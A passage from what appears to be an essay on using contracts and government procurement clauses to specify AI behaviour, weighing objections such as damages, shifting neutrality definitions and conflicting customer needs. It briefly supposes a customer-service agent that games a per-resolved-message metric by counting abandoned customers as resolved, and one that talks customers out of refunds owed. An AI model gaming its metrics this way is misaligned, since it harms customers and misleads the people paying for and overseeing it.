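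Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. This is close to the sceptic's premise that nobody knows at signing what a system will do, and the buyer used it here as a reason to distrust the seller. If the department can't inspect a model for hidden limits, it has to rely on promises, tests and the right to leave the contract, much as the retailer does.

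### Objections to using a contract as a specification

Companies negotiate contracts to protect their own interests. The retailer and its supplier might both profit from an agent that talks customers out of refunds they are owed, and the contract wouldn't stop them. The contract could give those customers rights they can enforce, but OpenAI's standard terms rule this out. The best protection for outsiders is law that the parties can't waive, such as the EU's product liability rules. Under the lower bound that Kolt and colleagues propose, the agent itself would have to respect such law.

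A government buyer is supposed to act for the public, but its definition of neutrality can still change. The GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example, and a different administration might name a different dogma. If the definition depends on who is buying, a purchasing clause is a poor place to settle it for everyone.

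Another objection is that damages put a price on behaviour that a specification is meant to prevent. If a repair costs the supplier $600,000 and the most it can owe the retailer is $480,000, paying damages is cheaper than fixing the fault. The repair becomes the cheaper option if a hundred shops have the same fault and each can prove a loss that large, because the supplier then faces $48 million in claims. Damages therefore deter widespread faults better than faults that hurt one small customer.

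Contracts can also provide remedies other than money. OpenAI's agreement states that damages alone can't make up for a leak of confidential information, and it lets the injured party seek other relief, such as an order to stop. The Department of Energy can suspend a function. But both remedies apply only after someone has noticed the harm, so preventing the first case depends on training or software limits.

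An agent can also satisfy the wording of a contract while defeating its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists' work about jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will drill pupils for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair may recommend unnecessary repairs.

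A supplier that charges per resolved message and trains its agent on that measure has the same problem, because messages from customers who give up can count as resolved. The economists' lesson is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure when it competes with something that is hard to measure. The supplier could train the agent on a broader specification and use the contract's measures only to check the result.

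Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train for. GSA's March draft let the government use its own benchmarks without disclosing them, but a seller can't price a promise without knowing how the buyer will measure it. The June draft would make the government explain why it found a violation. The retailer could similarly agree on the kinds of cases in advance and withhold the cases themselves until after the test.

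Finally, one model serves thousands of customers, whose contracts may conflict. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, even though it uses the provider's model on standard terms it can't negotiate. Jenner & Block note that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

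Layering instructions resolves many of these conflicts. The developer trains one specification into the model for everyone, and each customer adds its own instructions within its limits. Two shops can then have different refund policies, and each can hold its supplier to its own policy. The Department of Energy clause allows similar variation, since it governs default answers and lets a user ask for a particular political perspective.

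Layers don't help when one customer needs a limit that another wants removed. A supplier can't promise a hospital that a model is unable to do something and also promise an army that the same model will do it on request. The supplier could put the restriction in a filter and switch it off for the army, but its promise to the hospital would then cover only the filter. The supplier would need two models to give both customers what they asked for.
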